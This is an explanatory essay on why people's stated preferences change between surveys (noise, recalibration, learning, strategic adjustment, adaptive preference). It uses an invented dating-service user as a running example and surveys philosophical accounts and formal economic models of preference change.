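# Do Feedback and Matching Change Stated Preferences? Telling Shifted Preferences from Learned Ones

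## What can change when a stated preference changes

A stated preference is what a person says they want, given as a rating, a ranking or a list of criteria. Psychologists collect stated preferences about partners, universities about degree courses, and AI developers about their models' answers. When the same person answers twice, the two answers often differ. The person's tastes may have changed, they may have learned something in between, or they may have answered a little carelessly both times.

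In an invented example, Nora joins a matching service in January. The service asks her to rank five criteria for a partner, and she puts attractive first, then funny, well educated, ambitious and patient. Over the spring she writes to several attractive, well-educated men, and they turn her down. In May the service introduces her to Daniel, who left school at sixteen and doesn't mind waiting when she is late, and they start seeing each other. In June the service asks her to rank the criteria again, and she puts funny first, then patient, attractive, ambitious and well educated.

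On Nora's list, patient has climbed three places, attractive and well educated have each dropped two, and funny has moved from second to first. Nothing that happened to Nora in the spring had much to do with humour. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* notes that, in questionnaires on quality of life, a fall in the relative importance of one item implies a rise for others. Funny may likewise have risen only because another trait fell.

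### Six explanations of the June list

Perhaps nothing about Nora changed. If attractive, funny and patient matter about equally to her, their order on a given day depends on her mood, and a third list in July could easily look like January's. This is measurement noise, random variation in a person's answers when their preference has stayed the same. If noise explains the whole change, Nora felt much the same in June as in January and had no particular reason for the new order. That is less likely for a jump of three places out of five than for a swap between neighbours, but one person's list is weak evidence either way. When answers contain noise, an extreme first answer also tends to be followed by a milder one, an effect called regression to the mean.

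Unlike random noise, recalibration is a systematic change in how a person uses the rating scale, so the rating changes even though the preference stays the same. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give the example of a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, with 10 as the worst pain imaginable. After experiencing renal colic, the patient has a new idea of the worst pain imaginable and rates the same back pain at 3. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 health studies that used qualitative methods, also linked recalibration to comparisons with one's own earlier health and with people in poorer health.

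Recalibration is probably the weakest of the six explanations in Nora's case, because she ranked her criteria directly instead of rating them on a scale. If the service had asked her for ratings out of 10 and sorted them into a list, she might have kept 9 and 10 for things she can't do without after a difficult spring. Every rating would then fall, but the order would stay the same. Recalibration could reorder the list only if it affected some criteria more than others, and it would then be hard to distinguish from a real change in importance. What Nora meant by her criteria could still have changed. "Well educated" might have meant a degree in January and wide reading in June, which Vanier and colleagues would class as reconceptualization.

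A third possibility is that Nora learned something about the people available. Say she ranked "well educated" third because she wants good conversation and assumed that graduates provide it. A few dull exchanges with graduates and one good evening with Daniel would correct that assumption. She would then think that she still wants good conversation as much as before, but was wrong to use education as a guide to it.

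In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) distinguish learning about one's own reactions from learning about objective circumstances. One of the three economists had expected to dislike celeriac, but finally tried it and liked it. For this to apply to Nora, she would have to notice how much she enjoys being around a patient man and believe that she would have enjoyed it just as much in January. On this account, her taste hasn't changed, and her January list was a bad forecast of it.

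Delaney and colleagues built an experiment to study this kind of learning. They gave 646 online participants a budget to spend on imaginary fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Participants started with a rough guess at each fruit's value and could learn the true value only by buying it. They learned most of the values, then sampled less and less, leaving some fruits untried. The remaining errors tended to be underestimates, because participants soon bought the fruits they overrated and corrected their guesses, but had little reason to buy the ones they underrated. Similarly, if the service had not introduced Nora to Daniel, she might have gone on ranking patience last for years, and her answers would have looked stable. The researchers assigned the hidden values themselves, so the experiment assumes that people have fixed values to discover. Many psychologists doubt this and think that people often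 construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations are salient at the time.

In strategic adjustment, Nora changes her stated preferences because her chances have changed, or her estimate of them has. She need not want anything different or have discovered anything about what she likes. She might reason that the men she likes best turn her down, that listing "attractive" first will bring more rejections, and that she would do better asking for something she can get. If attractive men began writing back, she would return to January's order. In *Implicit and explicit compromises in long-term partner choice*, Williams and Sulikowski (2020) distinguish people who compromise by lowering their declared ideals from people who keep their ideals and choose a partner who falls short of them. Someone who keeps her ideals and picks Daniel anyway is plainly adjusting to her chances,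 but someone who lowers her ideals is harder to classify. She may be managing her expectations, or she may have stopped wanting what she couldn't have, which philosophers call an adaptive preference.

That last case is a preference shift, in which a person comes to value something more or less than before and nothing they learned explains the change. Nora would have to think that the list was right for her in January but no longer is. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues observe in *Preference Change* that most models of rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do, and they propose a model in which preferences can also change without any measurable change in belief.

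In real cases, it is hard to tell whether a preference has shifted or the person has learned something. Driebe, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences*, followed up 204 people about 13 years after a speed-dating study. Among those who had since had a child or intended to, the average importance of a family-oriented partner rose from 3.85 to 4.23 on a five-point scale. Among those with neither children nor plans for them, it fell from 2.89 to 2.58. Parenthood seems to have changed what people value, but parents have also learned a good deal about what raising children takes, which would explain the figures nearly as well.

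Several of the six explanations can hold at once, and Nora's own account of which ones do is only weak evidence. Driebe and colleagues asked their participants how their ideals had changed, compared the replies with the actual changes in their ratings, and found an average correlation of .20. Participants tended to believe that a partner's status and resources had come to matter less to them, although their ratings had gone up. Noise in the ratings must explain some of the low correlation, and Nora has to look back over only five months, while the participants looked back over 13 years. Still, researchers who want to separate the explanations need more than two lists and an interview.

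### Ideals, minimum standards and weights

Nora's lists rank her criteria by importance, but importance is only one thing people can mean when they say what they want. In *What is a Mate Preference*, Conroy-Beam, Walter and Duarte point out that researchers who all claim to study partner preferences measure several different things. An ideal is the level of a trait a person would choose if they could have anyone. A minimum standard is the lowest level they would accept. A weight is how much the trait counts towards their overall judgment of someone.

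A made-up example shows the difference between a weight and a minimum standard. Daniel scores 5 out of 10 for attractiveness and 9 for patience. Marcus, one of the men who turned Nora down, scores 8 and 4. If Nora gives attractiveness a weight of 3 and patience a weight of 1, Marcus's total is (3 × 8) + (1 × 4) = 28 and Daniel's is (3 × 5) + (1 × 9) = 24. If she also has a minimum standard of 6 for attractiveness, she rules Daniel out however patient he is.

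If the rejections lower that minimum to 4, Daniel becomes acceptable, but Nora still rates Marcus higher, and her ideal may still be a 9. If her weights instead change to 2 and 2 while the minimum stays at 6, Daniel's total is 28 and Marcus's is 24, but she still won't consider Daniel. With an ideal, a person can have too much of a trait. If Nora's ideal for patience is 7, Daniel is two points too patient for her, whereas under a weight every extra point counts in his favour.

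Studies differ in which of these they ask about. As Conroy-Beam and colleagues recount, David Buss's 1989 survey asked people to rate and rank the importance of various traits. A year later, Douglas Kenrick's group asked for the minimum and maximum percentile a person would accept on many of the same traits. Kenrick's minimums could fall while ratings on Buss's questions held steady, without any contradiction. A study's labels don't always show which one it measured. Driebe and colleagues write about "ideals", but their participants rated importance, which is closer to a weight.

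Studies have reached different conclusions about which format best describes people's preferences. Conroy-Beam and colleagues created simulated agents with the traits and preferences of real couples, let the agents pair off under different rules, and checked how often each rule reproduced the real couples. Rules based on a candidate's distance from an ideal did best. In earlier experiments by Brandner and colleagues, where people chose between two hypothetical partners, weights did better. The results may differ because choosing between two descriptions is very different from competing for partners who also have to choose you.

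Economists traditionally use "preference" more narrowly, to mean an ordering of options that shows up in choice. In that sense, if Nora would still choose Marcus over Daniel when both are available, her preference between them has not changed, regardless of what she wrote in June.

### Checking what people say against what they do

A revealed preference is what a person's choices or reactions imply they want. We would infer Nora's from whom she writes to and whom she enjoys meeting. Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, compared stated and revealed preferences among 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated how desirable each of 35 traits would be in an ideal partner. They then rated their actual partner or, if single, the person they most wanted to be with on the same traits, and reported how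 drawn they were to that person. A trait's revealed importance was how strongly ratings of that person on the trait were associated with attraction to them.

"A good lover" ranked 12th among the stated preferences and first among the revealed ones. "Attractive" rose from 16th as stated to 8th as revealed, while "patient" fell from 10th to 18th. On average, then, people's reactions resemble Nora's January list more than her June one, which is a reason to hesitate before concluding that the June list is more honest. But revealed preferences can also be biased, because participants supplied the trait ratings themselves, and someone in love may well call their partner a good lover because they are in love.

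Researchers measure stability with a retest correlation, which compares the same people's answers to the same question at two times. A value of 1 means everyone kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 means the earlier answers don't help predict the later ones. For partner preferences, Driebe and colleagues cite earlier correlations of .85 after three weeks, .65 after five months and between .35 and .51 after three years, and their own study found an average of .42 after 13 years. Preferences are unlikely to change much in three weeks, so most of the difference between .85 and 1 is presumably noise. The lower correlations over longer periods probably reflect real change as well, though the studies used different questionnaires and the figures don't fall steadily with time. A retest correlation also misses any change that everyone shares. If everyone in a sample rated looks exactly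 one point less important the second time, the correlation would still be 1.

A stated preference can be stable and still have little predictive validity, which is how well it forecasts later choices, partners or satisfaction. Eastwick and colleagues found that people were more attracted to someone who matched their own pattern of ideals. The standardized effect was .19, so a match one standard deviation closer went with attraction about a fifth of a standard deviation stronger. The effect fell to .11 once the analysis also accounted for how well the person matched the ideals people hold in general, which had about three times as large an effect. For single traits, the average effect was .04. Even a genuine change in how much Nora values patience should therefore only slightly change a forecast of whom she will like.

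### Which answer should count

In July the service has to choose Nora's next matches, in case things with Daniel don't work out, and it can use either of two lists of her preferences. If she learned something in the spring, the June list is the better guide. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) offers some support for trusting later answers. Participants chose between the same pairs of lotteries over five rounds. Those who had picked different lotteries from the same pair in the first and fifth rounds then said which they preferred. They chose the one from the fifth round 71% of the time and the one from the first round 25.5% of the time. The fifth-round choice was also fresher in memory, which may have raised the 71% figure somewhat.

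Even so, Nora can only have learned from what she experienced. She learned something about her chances from the men who turned her down, but almost nothing about how she would have felt in a relationship with one of them. The preferences she stated in June are therefore more reliable on patience than on looks.

If the difference between Nora's January and June lists was noise, neither list is more accurate, and the service should average them. If she recalibrated her ratings, the service needs to convert both lists to a common scale before comparing them. If she was adjusting strategically, the January list is still the better record of what she wants, while the June list better reflects what she thinks she can get. If the service then found a way to introduce her to more men who are both attractive and willing to date her, it should go back to the January list.

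A preference shift leaves a harder problem, because both of Nora's lists were correct when she wrote them and no further fact about her tastes settles which one to serve. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests that the answer should depend on what caused the shift. The earlier preference seems the right measure of a person's welfare if they have given in to temptation, and the later one if illness or parenthood has changed their circumstances. Nora's shift in the spring fits neither case very well. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which concerns AI systems such as recommenders, adds that people have preferences about how their preferences change, and distinguishes permissible change from manipulation. Nora might be glad that knowing Daniel led her to value patience, but she might object if she learned that the service had steered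 her towards it because it had the most trouble matching patient men.

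## Philosophical accounts of preference change

Philosophers began studying preference change partly because of a question about justice. Utilitarians judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants, which is a problem if the policy also shaped those wants. The social theorist Jon Elster set out this problem in "Sour grapes", an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams, and then in a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983).

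### The fox and the grapes

Elster's model of an adaptive preference is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his distaste is a poor reason for giving them to someone else, even though a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping from him something he doesn't want.

The fox stops wanting grapes without deciding to. Wanting things one can't get is unpleasant, and Elster thinks that something like a drive relieves the tension "behind my back", without the person noticing. He contrasts this with character planning, in which someone recognises their frustration, understands its cause and deliberately tries to change what they want, as Stoics and Buddhists recommended. For Nora, adaptation would mean that looks came to seem less important after a run of rejections. Character planning would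 mean that she told herself in April to stop chasing men who don't write back, and made a point of noticing what she liked about the others.

Elster expects adaptation and character planning to change preferences differently. Adaptation usually lowers a person's opinion of the options they can't have, and tends to go further than it needs to, while character planning raises their opinion of the ones they can. In a less than perfect marriage, he writes, a man can dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. We can't tell from Nora's June list which of these she did, because "patient" can't rise in a ranking without something else falling. Ratings would be more informative. If she had lowered "attractive" from 9 to 5 and kept "patient" at 6, that would look like sour grapes. Even so, Elster thinks that in general we can tell the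 two apart only by looking at how the change happened.

The fox is a slightly awkward example of preference change, because in La Fontaine's French version he wrongly declares the grapes too green but still likes ripe ones. Elster distinguishes false beliefs from changed preferences using an employee who misses a promotion. "My superiors fear my ability" is a false belief about the situation, while "the top job isn't worth having" is a changed evaluation of it. Nora could likewise have decided, without evidence, that attractive men are vain. She would then rank "attractive" lower because of a belief, even though she had learned nothing.

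Ben Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster does not clearly distinguish adaptation from character planning. Elster calls adaptation a causal process, but deliberate planning has causes too. He calls it unconscious, but people also come to want food and sleep unconsciously, and nobody thinks worse of those wants. He also suggests that drives shape adaptive preferences, while character planning works through preferences about one's own preferences. Colburn responds with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife wants to have only obedient desires and so unconsciously suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes. Her higher-order preference causes the change, yet it may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little.

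Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because their real explanation has to stay hidden from the person who holds them. He uses the philosopher Roger Crisp's example of a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience come to want ice cream, and would give the usual reasons for wanting it. Once they find out about the advertisements, they either find some other reason to want it or begin to treat the desire as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox can't keep believing the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because he can't reach them.

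The matching service could therefore tell Nora that the rejections probably put her off good-looking men, and see whether she changes her list. Her response would be useful evidence about what she wants now, but much weaker evidence about what caused the June list, because people can be glad of a preference, or find new reasons for it, almost regardless of how it arose.

### Moving between town and country

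The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen had argued that a farm labourer's reluctance to move to the city needn't reflect a permanent dislike of it, because people's preferences about where to live usually come from past experience. Elster asks what it would mean if the labourer moved and then came to prefer the city. He may have learned what city life is like, or he may have become used to it and resigned himself to it. Many economists avoid this question by assuming that tastes stay fixed while information and circumstances change. Elster's answer is to see what happens when the labourer goes home:

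1. Ask the labourer in the country which life he prefers. He prefers the country.
2. Move him to the city and, after a while, ask again. He now prefers the city.
3. Send him back to the country, changing as little else as possible.
4. Ask a third time.

Someone who prefers the country might move to the city, come to prefer it, and then move back. If he still prefers the city, Elster would say he had learned something, because he kept his knowledge of the city after returning. If he prefers the country again, each preference probably depended on where he was living, and he had only got used to his surroundings.

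Suppose, however, that the labourer started betting at a dog track in the city and now can't stop. Back in his village he still wants to live in the city, because the village has no track. His preference hasn't reversed, so by this criterion he learned something, but he only developed a craving. Elster himself mentions addiction and concedes that irreversibility isn't enough to show learning. The same problem arises with any lasting preference shift. If city life permanently changed what the labourer enjoys, without teaching him anything about what he had enjoyed before, he would give the same third answer as someone who had learned.

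A reversal is hard to interpret too. The labourer might go home, find the village livelier than he remembered, and change his mind back because he has learned more. He might also forget what he liked about the city. If Nora went back to her January order as soon as attractive men wrote to her, she might have had an adaptive preference, or she might have wanted the same thing throughout and adjusted her list to her chances. An experimenter who uses reversal therefore has to control what people learn while the original conditions are being restored, and what they stand to gain from their answers.

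Elster cares about the distinction because he thinks learned preferences deserve more weight. Someone who has tried both city and country life is better placed to compare them than someone who has tried only one. He imagines a policy of letting people experiment with alternatives before they commit themselves, but he thinks it would have drawbacks. He suggests that people who grew up spending every second year in the countryside would make a better-informed choice but would have less character. If the labourer merely prefers wherever he happens to live, his preferences give no guidance, because each place is better by the preferences he has while living there.

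Elster also tentatively proposes a condition that requires only a person's rankings before and after their options change. A preference between two things may weaken into indifference, or indifference may become a preference, but a strict preference should not reverse. In symbols, if P₁ and P₂ are strict preference under the old and new options, there should be no x and y for which x P₁ y and y P₂ x. For example, a fox who gives up on grapes has no reason to reverse his order of raspberries and strawberries. Elster's example of a reversal is a free man who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard but, once inside, ranks being a guard above being a prisoner and even above being free.

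With a weight of 3 on attractiveness and 1 on patience, Nora preferred Marcus to Daniel by 28 to 24. Suppose Marcus then turns her down and her weights drift to 2.5 and 1.5. Both men now total 26, which Elster's condition allows. If the weights drift to 2 and 2, Daniel wins by 28 to 24, and Elster would take this reversal as a sign of adaptation. But we would also expect a reversal if a few evenings with Daniel had taught Nora how much she likes patient men. The condition is informative only when nothing except the options has changed, and people who are turned down or matched usually learn something as well.

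### Whether adapted preferences should count for less

Elster thinks that a gain in autonomy can outweigh a loss of satisfaction, and his main example is the Industrial Revolution. He supposes that people were fairly content before it, that it raised their wants faster than it satisfied them, and that they would still have been miserable if they had gone back. A utilitarian who can add up satisfaction would have to recommend the old world. Elster finds this unacceptable because people had become more autonomous, no longer adjusting their wants to what they could get. He admits that some of their frustration may have come from unrealistic expectations of getting ahead, which a utilitarian could reasonably discount, and that it isn't clear how much frustration would remain without them.

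Sen worries about people who have never had enough. In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum recounts a survey he often used. A year after the Bengal famine of 1943, researchers from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health questioned people near Calcutta, including many widows and widowers. Of the widowers, 45.6% described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of the widows, although widows in India tended to have worse health and nutrition. Sen concluded that a government guided by people's satisfaction would neglect those who had quietly accepted their deprivation.

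The survey is better evidence for that conclusion than for a claim about preferences, because respondents reported how healthy they were. The widows may have wanted good health as much as anyone but had a lower standard for calling themselves well. Such recalibration would still mislead a government, but the government could correct for it by measuring health directly, and nobody would need to decide whether to override what the widows wanted.

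Nussbaum thinks Elster's account of adaptation is both too broad and too narrow. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and other children want to fly like birds or play professional basketball. Most give up these wishes when they see they can't fulfill them, much as the fox gave up the grapes, and are probably better off for it. Elster's account also leaves out people who never wanted what they can't have. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* likewise treats sour grapes as only one type of adaptation.

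In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards, they demanded clean water and electricity from the local government. Elster's fox gives up something he had wanted, whereas these women had known no other way to live. Nussbaum considers their earlier contentment a bad guide to policy because of what they lacked. She lists central capabilities that everyone has a right to, such as being able to have good health and bodily integrity, and gives an adapted preference less weight when it involves accepting the lack of one of these.

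Critics call this paternalism, since Nussbaum's list may conflict with what people say they want. She replies that governments should secure the capability and leave people free not to use it, so a woman who has enough to eat may still fast. She also gives people's desires a limited role in justifying the list, and thinks it matters that the women in Andhra Pradesh would not choose to go back. The programme produced that preference, so it isn't sufficient evidence on its own, but the women have now lived both ways. Her theory is much less useful for Nora. Nobody has a right to a good-looking partner, so if Nora gave up wanting one, Nussbaum would have no reason to discount the change.

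Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), keeps the link to deprivation but objects to treating deprived people as if they couldn't think for themselves. A woman who gives the best food to her husband and sons may know that she is hungry, and may have worked out that her security depends on their goodwill. This is closer to strategic adjustment than to sour grapes, and persuading her to value herself more would do little good if nothing else changed. Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive only if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, it formed under bad conditions, and the person would probably give it up under better ones. She wants development workers to treat this label as a suspicion and discuss it with the person concerned.

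The last part of the definition is hard to apply because often nobody can know what the woman would want under better conditions until somebody provides them. Better conditions would also change plenty of harmless preferences. Khader therefore still needs an account of basic flourishing to pick out the preferences that matter, which again raises the question of who writes it. She tries to keep the account minimal enough for people from different cultures to accept. In practice, her advice to find out what a person is trading off before calling her preference distorted seems right, and it also applies to a survey of people looking for partners.

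Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences without relying on a list of goods. He argues that it can be reasonable to fit one's preferences to one's options, and that a good adaptive preference differs from a bad one in that the person would endorse it on reflection. Nussbaum can presumably look back and approve of abandoning her opera career. The fox, on honest reflection, would have to admit that he had no reason to think the grapes were sour.

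A lot depends on what reflection involves. The philosopher Richard Brandt, whose work Nussbaum discusses, proposed that a desire is rational if it survives repeated, vivid exposure to the facts, without pressure or moralizing from anyone. One of his examples is a wealthy man who grew up poor and still buys second-hand clothes and eats stale bread. Brandt thought the man's desire to save would shrink once he understood where it came from. Nussbaum objects that we can't call the desire exaggerated without some view of how much saving is sensible, so the procedure relies on values even though it was supposed to use only facts.

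The bigger problem for Bruckner is that people reflect using values that may themselves have adapted. Friedman's obedient wife would reflect on her obedient desires and endorse them. Colburn requires independence as well as endorsement, so a preference fails if a hidden influence explains the values behind the endorsement. This excludes the wife's desires, but we again have to ask how a person came to want what they want, a question endorsement was supposed to let us skip.

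### When learning and shifting come together

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people something and change what they value at the same time. Such experiences make it harder to tell learning from a change in values. Becoming a parent teaches people what it is like to have a child of their own, which Paul thinks they can't know beforehand, and it also changes what they care about. Her best-known illustration is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand, but they may like it only because becoming vampires changed their preferences.

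Paul criticizes the standard method for making decisions, in which people estimate how good each outcome would be, multiply that by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Much of the value of having a child depends on what the experience will be like, so people who don't have one can't estimate that value. Even if they could, they would have to decide whether to use the preferences they have now or the ones that parenthood will give them. This may be why the parents in Driebe and colleagues' study are so hard to classify, since the same sleepless nights could have both taught them what a child needs and made them care about it.

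The main objection is that people can learn from others how much they would value an experience they can't imagine. If most people who resemble you are glad that they had children, you have some reason to expect that you would be glad too. Paul answers that averages may not fit you, and that someone who decides by them is no longer using their own view of what matters. She suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. The objection seems right about forecasting, since people often make good predictions about things they can't imagine. But it addresses only half of Paul's problem, because knowing that parents are glad doesn't settle how much their gladness should matter to someone who doesn't yet share their values.

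In Paul's examples the change mostly happens to people, whereas Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) looks at changes that people work towards. A student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, although she doesn't yet hear much in it. She can't fully explain why the effort is worthwhile, since only someone who already appreciates the music could do that. For now she may rely on the prospect of a good grade. Callard thinks the student also has a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she expects to understand better later and knows she grasps inadequately now. Elster's character planner, by contrast, already knows what he wants to want and why.

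Nora might have suspected in April that she was missing something about patient men, and kept seeing Daniel partly because he was free on Thursdays. If she slowly came to see what was good about him, she learned what patience was worth by coming to value it. This differs from discovering a taste she already had, as the economist who tried celeriac did, and from simply acquiring a new one.

One objection is that Callard doesn't need a new kind of reason, because the student's effort can be explained either by an ordinary desire to love music or by a desire for the grade. Callard can reply that a student who only wanted the grade would be satisfied once she got it, whereas an aspirant who got only the grade would feel that she had missed the point. A harder problem is that the account assumes there is a real value to grasp. Someone who has talked herself into admiring a dull composer could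 describe her progress in the same words as an aspirant.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) is about what to do when one's values differ over time. He proposes treating past, present and future selves rather like members of a group with a joint decision to make. Each self scores the options by its own values, and the person choosing takes a weighted average:

overall score = (past weight × past score) + (present weight × present score) + (future weight × future score)

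Suppose Nora has to choose between Marcus and Daniel in June, and she expects to return to her January values next year. Her January and future selves score Marcus 28 and Daniel 24, and her June self scores them 24 and 28. If she gives her January, June and future selves weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, Daniel wins by 26.4 to 25.6. If she moves 0.2 from her June self to her future self, Marcus wins by the same margin. Pettigrew thinks that past selves can have a claim on us, particularly when they made sacrifices for something we still benefit from, but he leaves people a good deal of freedom in setting the weights.

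The main objection is that the scores may not be comparable. A 28 from Nora in January and a 28 from Nora in June might stand for different strengths of feeling, just as two identical pain ratings might. Pettigrew argues that we can make such comparisons, but a matching service with two questionnaires would struggle to. Another problem is that the choice itself can create the future self whose scores are counted. If life with Daniel would make Nora very easily pleased, her future self will give him a high score, and the calculation will count that score in his favor, just as it would count the fox's contentment without the grapes as a reason to give up on them.

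### Four tests on one case

Suppose Nora stays with Daniel for three years. Her change of heart began in the way Elster describes. The rejections hurt, and without noticing she came to care less about good looks. Marcus now writes to say he made a mistake, but she isn't interested. A friend suggests that she only took to Daniel because better-looking men had turned her down. Nora thinks it over, agrees that this is probably how it started, and says she is glad it did. Daniel, however, has no job and is in no hurry to find one. Nora supports them both, has dropped her evening course and rarely sees her friends.

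Nora's preference is adaptive if we go by how the change came about, and Elster would give it less weight. But it didn't reverse when Marcus became available again, which makes it look learned. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Marcus's letter restored the option without putting her back where she was in January, and three years of attachment to Daniel could explain why she still prefers him without any learning.

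She also endorses the preference, which is enough for Bruckner. Colburn would want to know whether anything hidden still explains her endorsement, though she has at least heard the unflattering explanation and kept the preference. Whether the change left her better off depends on the measure. Daniel ranks above Marcus by her June weights but below him by her January weights, so neither set of weights can settle the question. She seems worse off in money, education and friendships, and Nussbaum would take those losses more seriously than Daniel's looks.

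The tests disagree partly because they apply to different questions. A service deciding whether to keep sending Nora good-looking men should probably go by her endorsement, since she gave it with three years' experience of the alternative. A friend worried about her should ask about the evening course. A researcher couldn't tell from either answer whether Nora discovered in the spring that she had always liked patient men or came to like them then. A lasting shift in her preferences would survive Marcus's letter as well as a discovery would, and she could be equally glad of either.

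## Formal models of learning and of changed tastes

Economists and decision theorists have proposed several models of what could happen between two lists like Nora's. Most of them fit one formula, in which a person values an option by adding up its attributes:

value = (weight₁ × expected quality₁) + (weight₂ × expected quality₂) + …

The earlier comparison of Marcus and Daniel used this formula, with scores out of 10 as the qualities. Only the word "expected" is new. In January Nora can't know how patient Daniel is, so his 9 is her best guess, an average of the scores she thinks possible, weighted by how likely each one is.

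### One reversal, three causes

In January, Nora gives attractiveness a weight of 3 and patience a weight of 1, and her totals are 28 for Marcus and 24 for Daniel. In June, the totals are reversed. At least three histories lead to these totals. Each pair of numbers below gives attractiveness first and patience second.

| What happened | Weights in June | Marcus's expected scores | Daniel's expected scores | June totals |
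|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her expectations changed | 3, 1 | 7, 3 | 6, 10 | 24 and 28 |
| She estimated her own weights better | 2, 2 (also true in January) | 8, 4 | 5, 9 | 24 and 28 |
| Her weights changed | 2, 2 (but 3, 1 in January) | 8, 4 | 5, 9 | 24 and 28 |

If her expectations changed, she found Marcus slightly worse than his profile suggested and Daniel slightly better. If she had misjudged her own weights, she would have enjoyed Daniel's company more than Marcus's even in January. If her weights changed, she would have enjoyed Marcus's company more than Daniel's in January, but Daniel's more than Marcus's in June.

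We can't tell from two rankings which of these happened, because a ranking shows only which total is larger. With the original scores, Marcus leads if attractiveness has more than 5/3 the weight of patience, and Daniel leads if it has less. The service could ask Nora to score both men again, which would reveal a change in her expectations. Asking for her weights would not separate the other two histories, which differ only in how much she would have enjoyed an evening in January that she never had. She would answer "2 and 2" in both.

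Economists call this an identification problem because several causes can produce the same data. To tell the causes apart, a model has to assume that something stays fixed.

### Keeping tastes fixed

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices or incomes. These include shadow prices, the implicit prices of things people produce for themselves. On their account, people want "music appreciation" rather than concerts themselves, and produce it from concerts, time and skill. Listening builds up the skill, which Stigler and Becker call consumption capital. A practised listener gets more appreciation from an hour of music, so its shadow price is lower for them and they consume more of it. Callard's music student would have the same taste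 for music throughout, but would start out bad at hearing it.

The same idea can reverse Nora's ranking. Suppose she gives companionship a weight of 1, and in January each point of a man's patience gave her one unit of it. After practicing all spring, she gets two. Daniel's total is now (3 × 5) + (1 × 18) = 33 and Marcus's is (3 × 8) + (1 × 8) = 32. She now prefers Daniel, although she values attractiveness and companionship as much as she did before.

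Stigler and Becker explain heroin addiction by reversing the effect of past use in the model. Each use reduces "euphoric capital", so the next dose produces less euphoria. If people cut back only a little on euphoria as it takes more heroin to produce, they take more and more heroin while enjoying it less. It follows that a tax should have a small effect on addicts of a harmful good and a large effect on devotees of something like music. Such predictions make the theory testable for whole markets.

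Stigler and Becker's thesis is close to untestable for one person's list, because nobody observes the skill directly. Whenever a weight seems to have changed, we can suppose that a skill changed by enough to explain it. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis can't be proved directly, and they ask economists to judge it by how useful it is. A separate sign of skill, such as being able to tell two recordings of a symphony apart, would help. Without one, "Nora got better at enjoying patience" and "Nora came to value patience more" describe the same facts.

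The philosopher Richard Bradley separates changes in belief from changes in taste. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) mostly studies changes in belief, using a theory in which the desirability of a prospect is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. One of his examples is a dinner guest who prefers to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that white is worth 8 with fish and 3 with meat, and red is worth 4 with fish and 7 with meat. If the guest thinks fish has a probability of 1/4, white is worth 4.25 and red 6.25, so he plans to bring red. He then phones, learns that the hosts are serving fish, and switches to white. His new preference is the one he already had on the supposition of fish.

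This suggests asking for conditional preferences beforehand, which allows a check that two rankings alone don't. Suppose Nora says in January that she would rank education above patience even if graduates turned out to be dull. If she then finds them dull and ranks patience higher, that discovery alone can't explain the change.

It is hard to know everything else she found out. Bradley notes that people are often unaware of all they have learned, and that how they learn something can affect them separately from what they learn. Someone who discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it may be affected by the experience as well as by learning that the snake is there. An evening with Daniel may likewise affect her separately from what she learns from it.

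Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, describes three models that differ in what they allow to change. In classical conditioning, only a person's information changes. Jeffrey conditioning also lets their prior beliefs change, and generalised conditioning lets their fundamental desires change as well. Each successive model explains more behaviour but rules out less. Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Preference change and conservatism*, argues that Bradley's approach is unrealistic and omits an important way in which preferences change.

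### Letting tastes change

Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, allow tastes to change in a restricted way. They describe each option by its position on several dimensions, of which only some are "motivationally salient", meaning that they affect what the person prefers. The value of an option is the sum of its values on the salient dimensions:

value of x = sum of vⱼ(xⱼ) over every salient dimension j

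The functions vⱼ stay the same, and a preference changes when a dimension becomes salient or stops being salient. The model relies mainly on two conditions. The first is that a person is indifferent between options that match on every salient dimension. The second is that if making further dimensions salient always changes a preference between two options, the options must differ on at least one of those further dimensions.

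If attractiveness stopped being salient for Nora, only patience would count, and Daniel would beat Marcus by 9 to 4. The model is stricter than a general claim that her weights changed, because switching her two dimensions on and off can never turn weights of 3 and 1 into 2 and 2. If looks have stopped mattering, Nora should also be indifferent between two equally patient men, even if one is much better-looking. With weights of 2 and 2, she would still pick the better-looking one.

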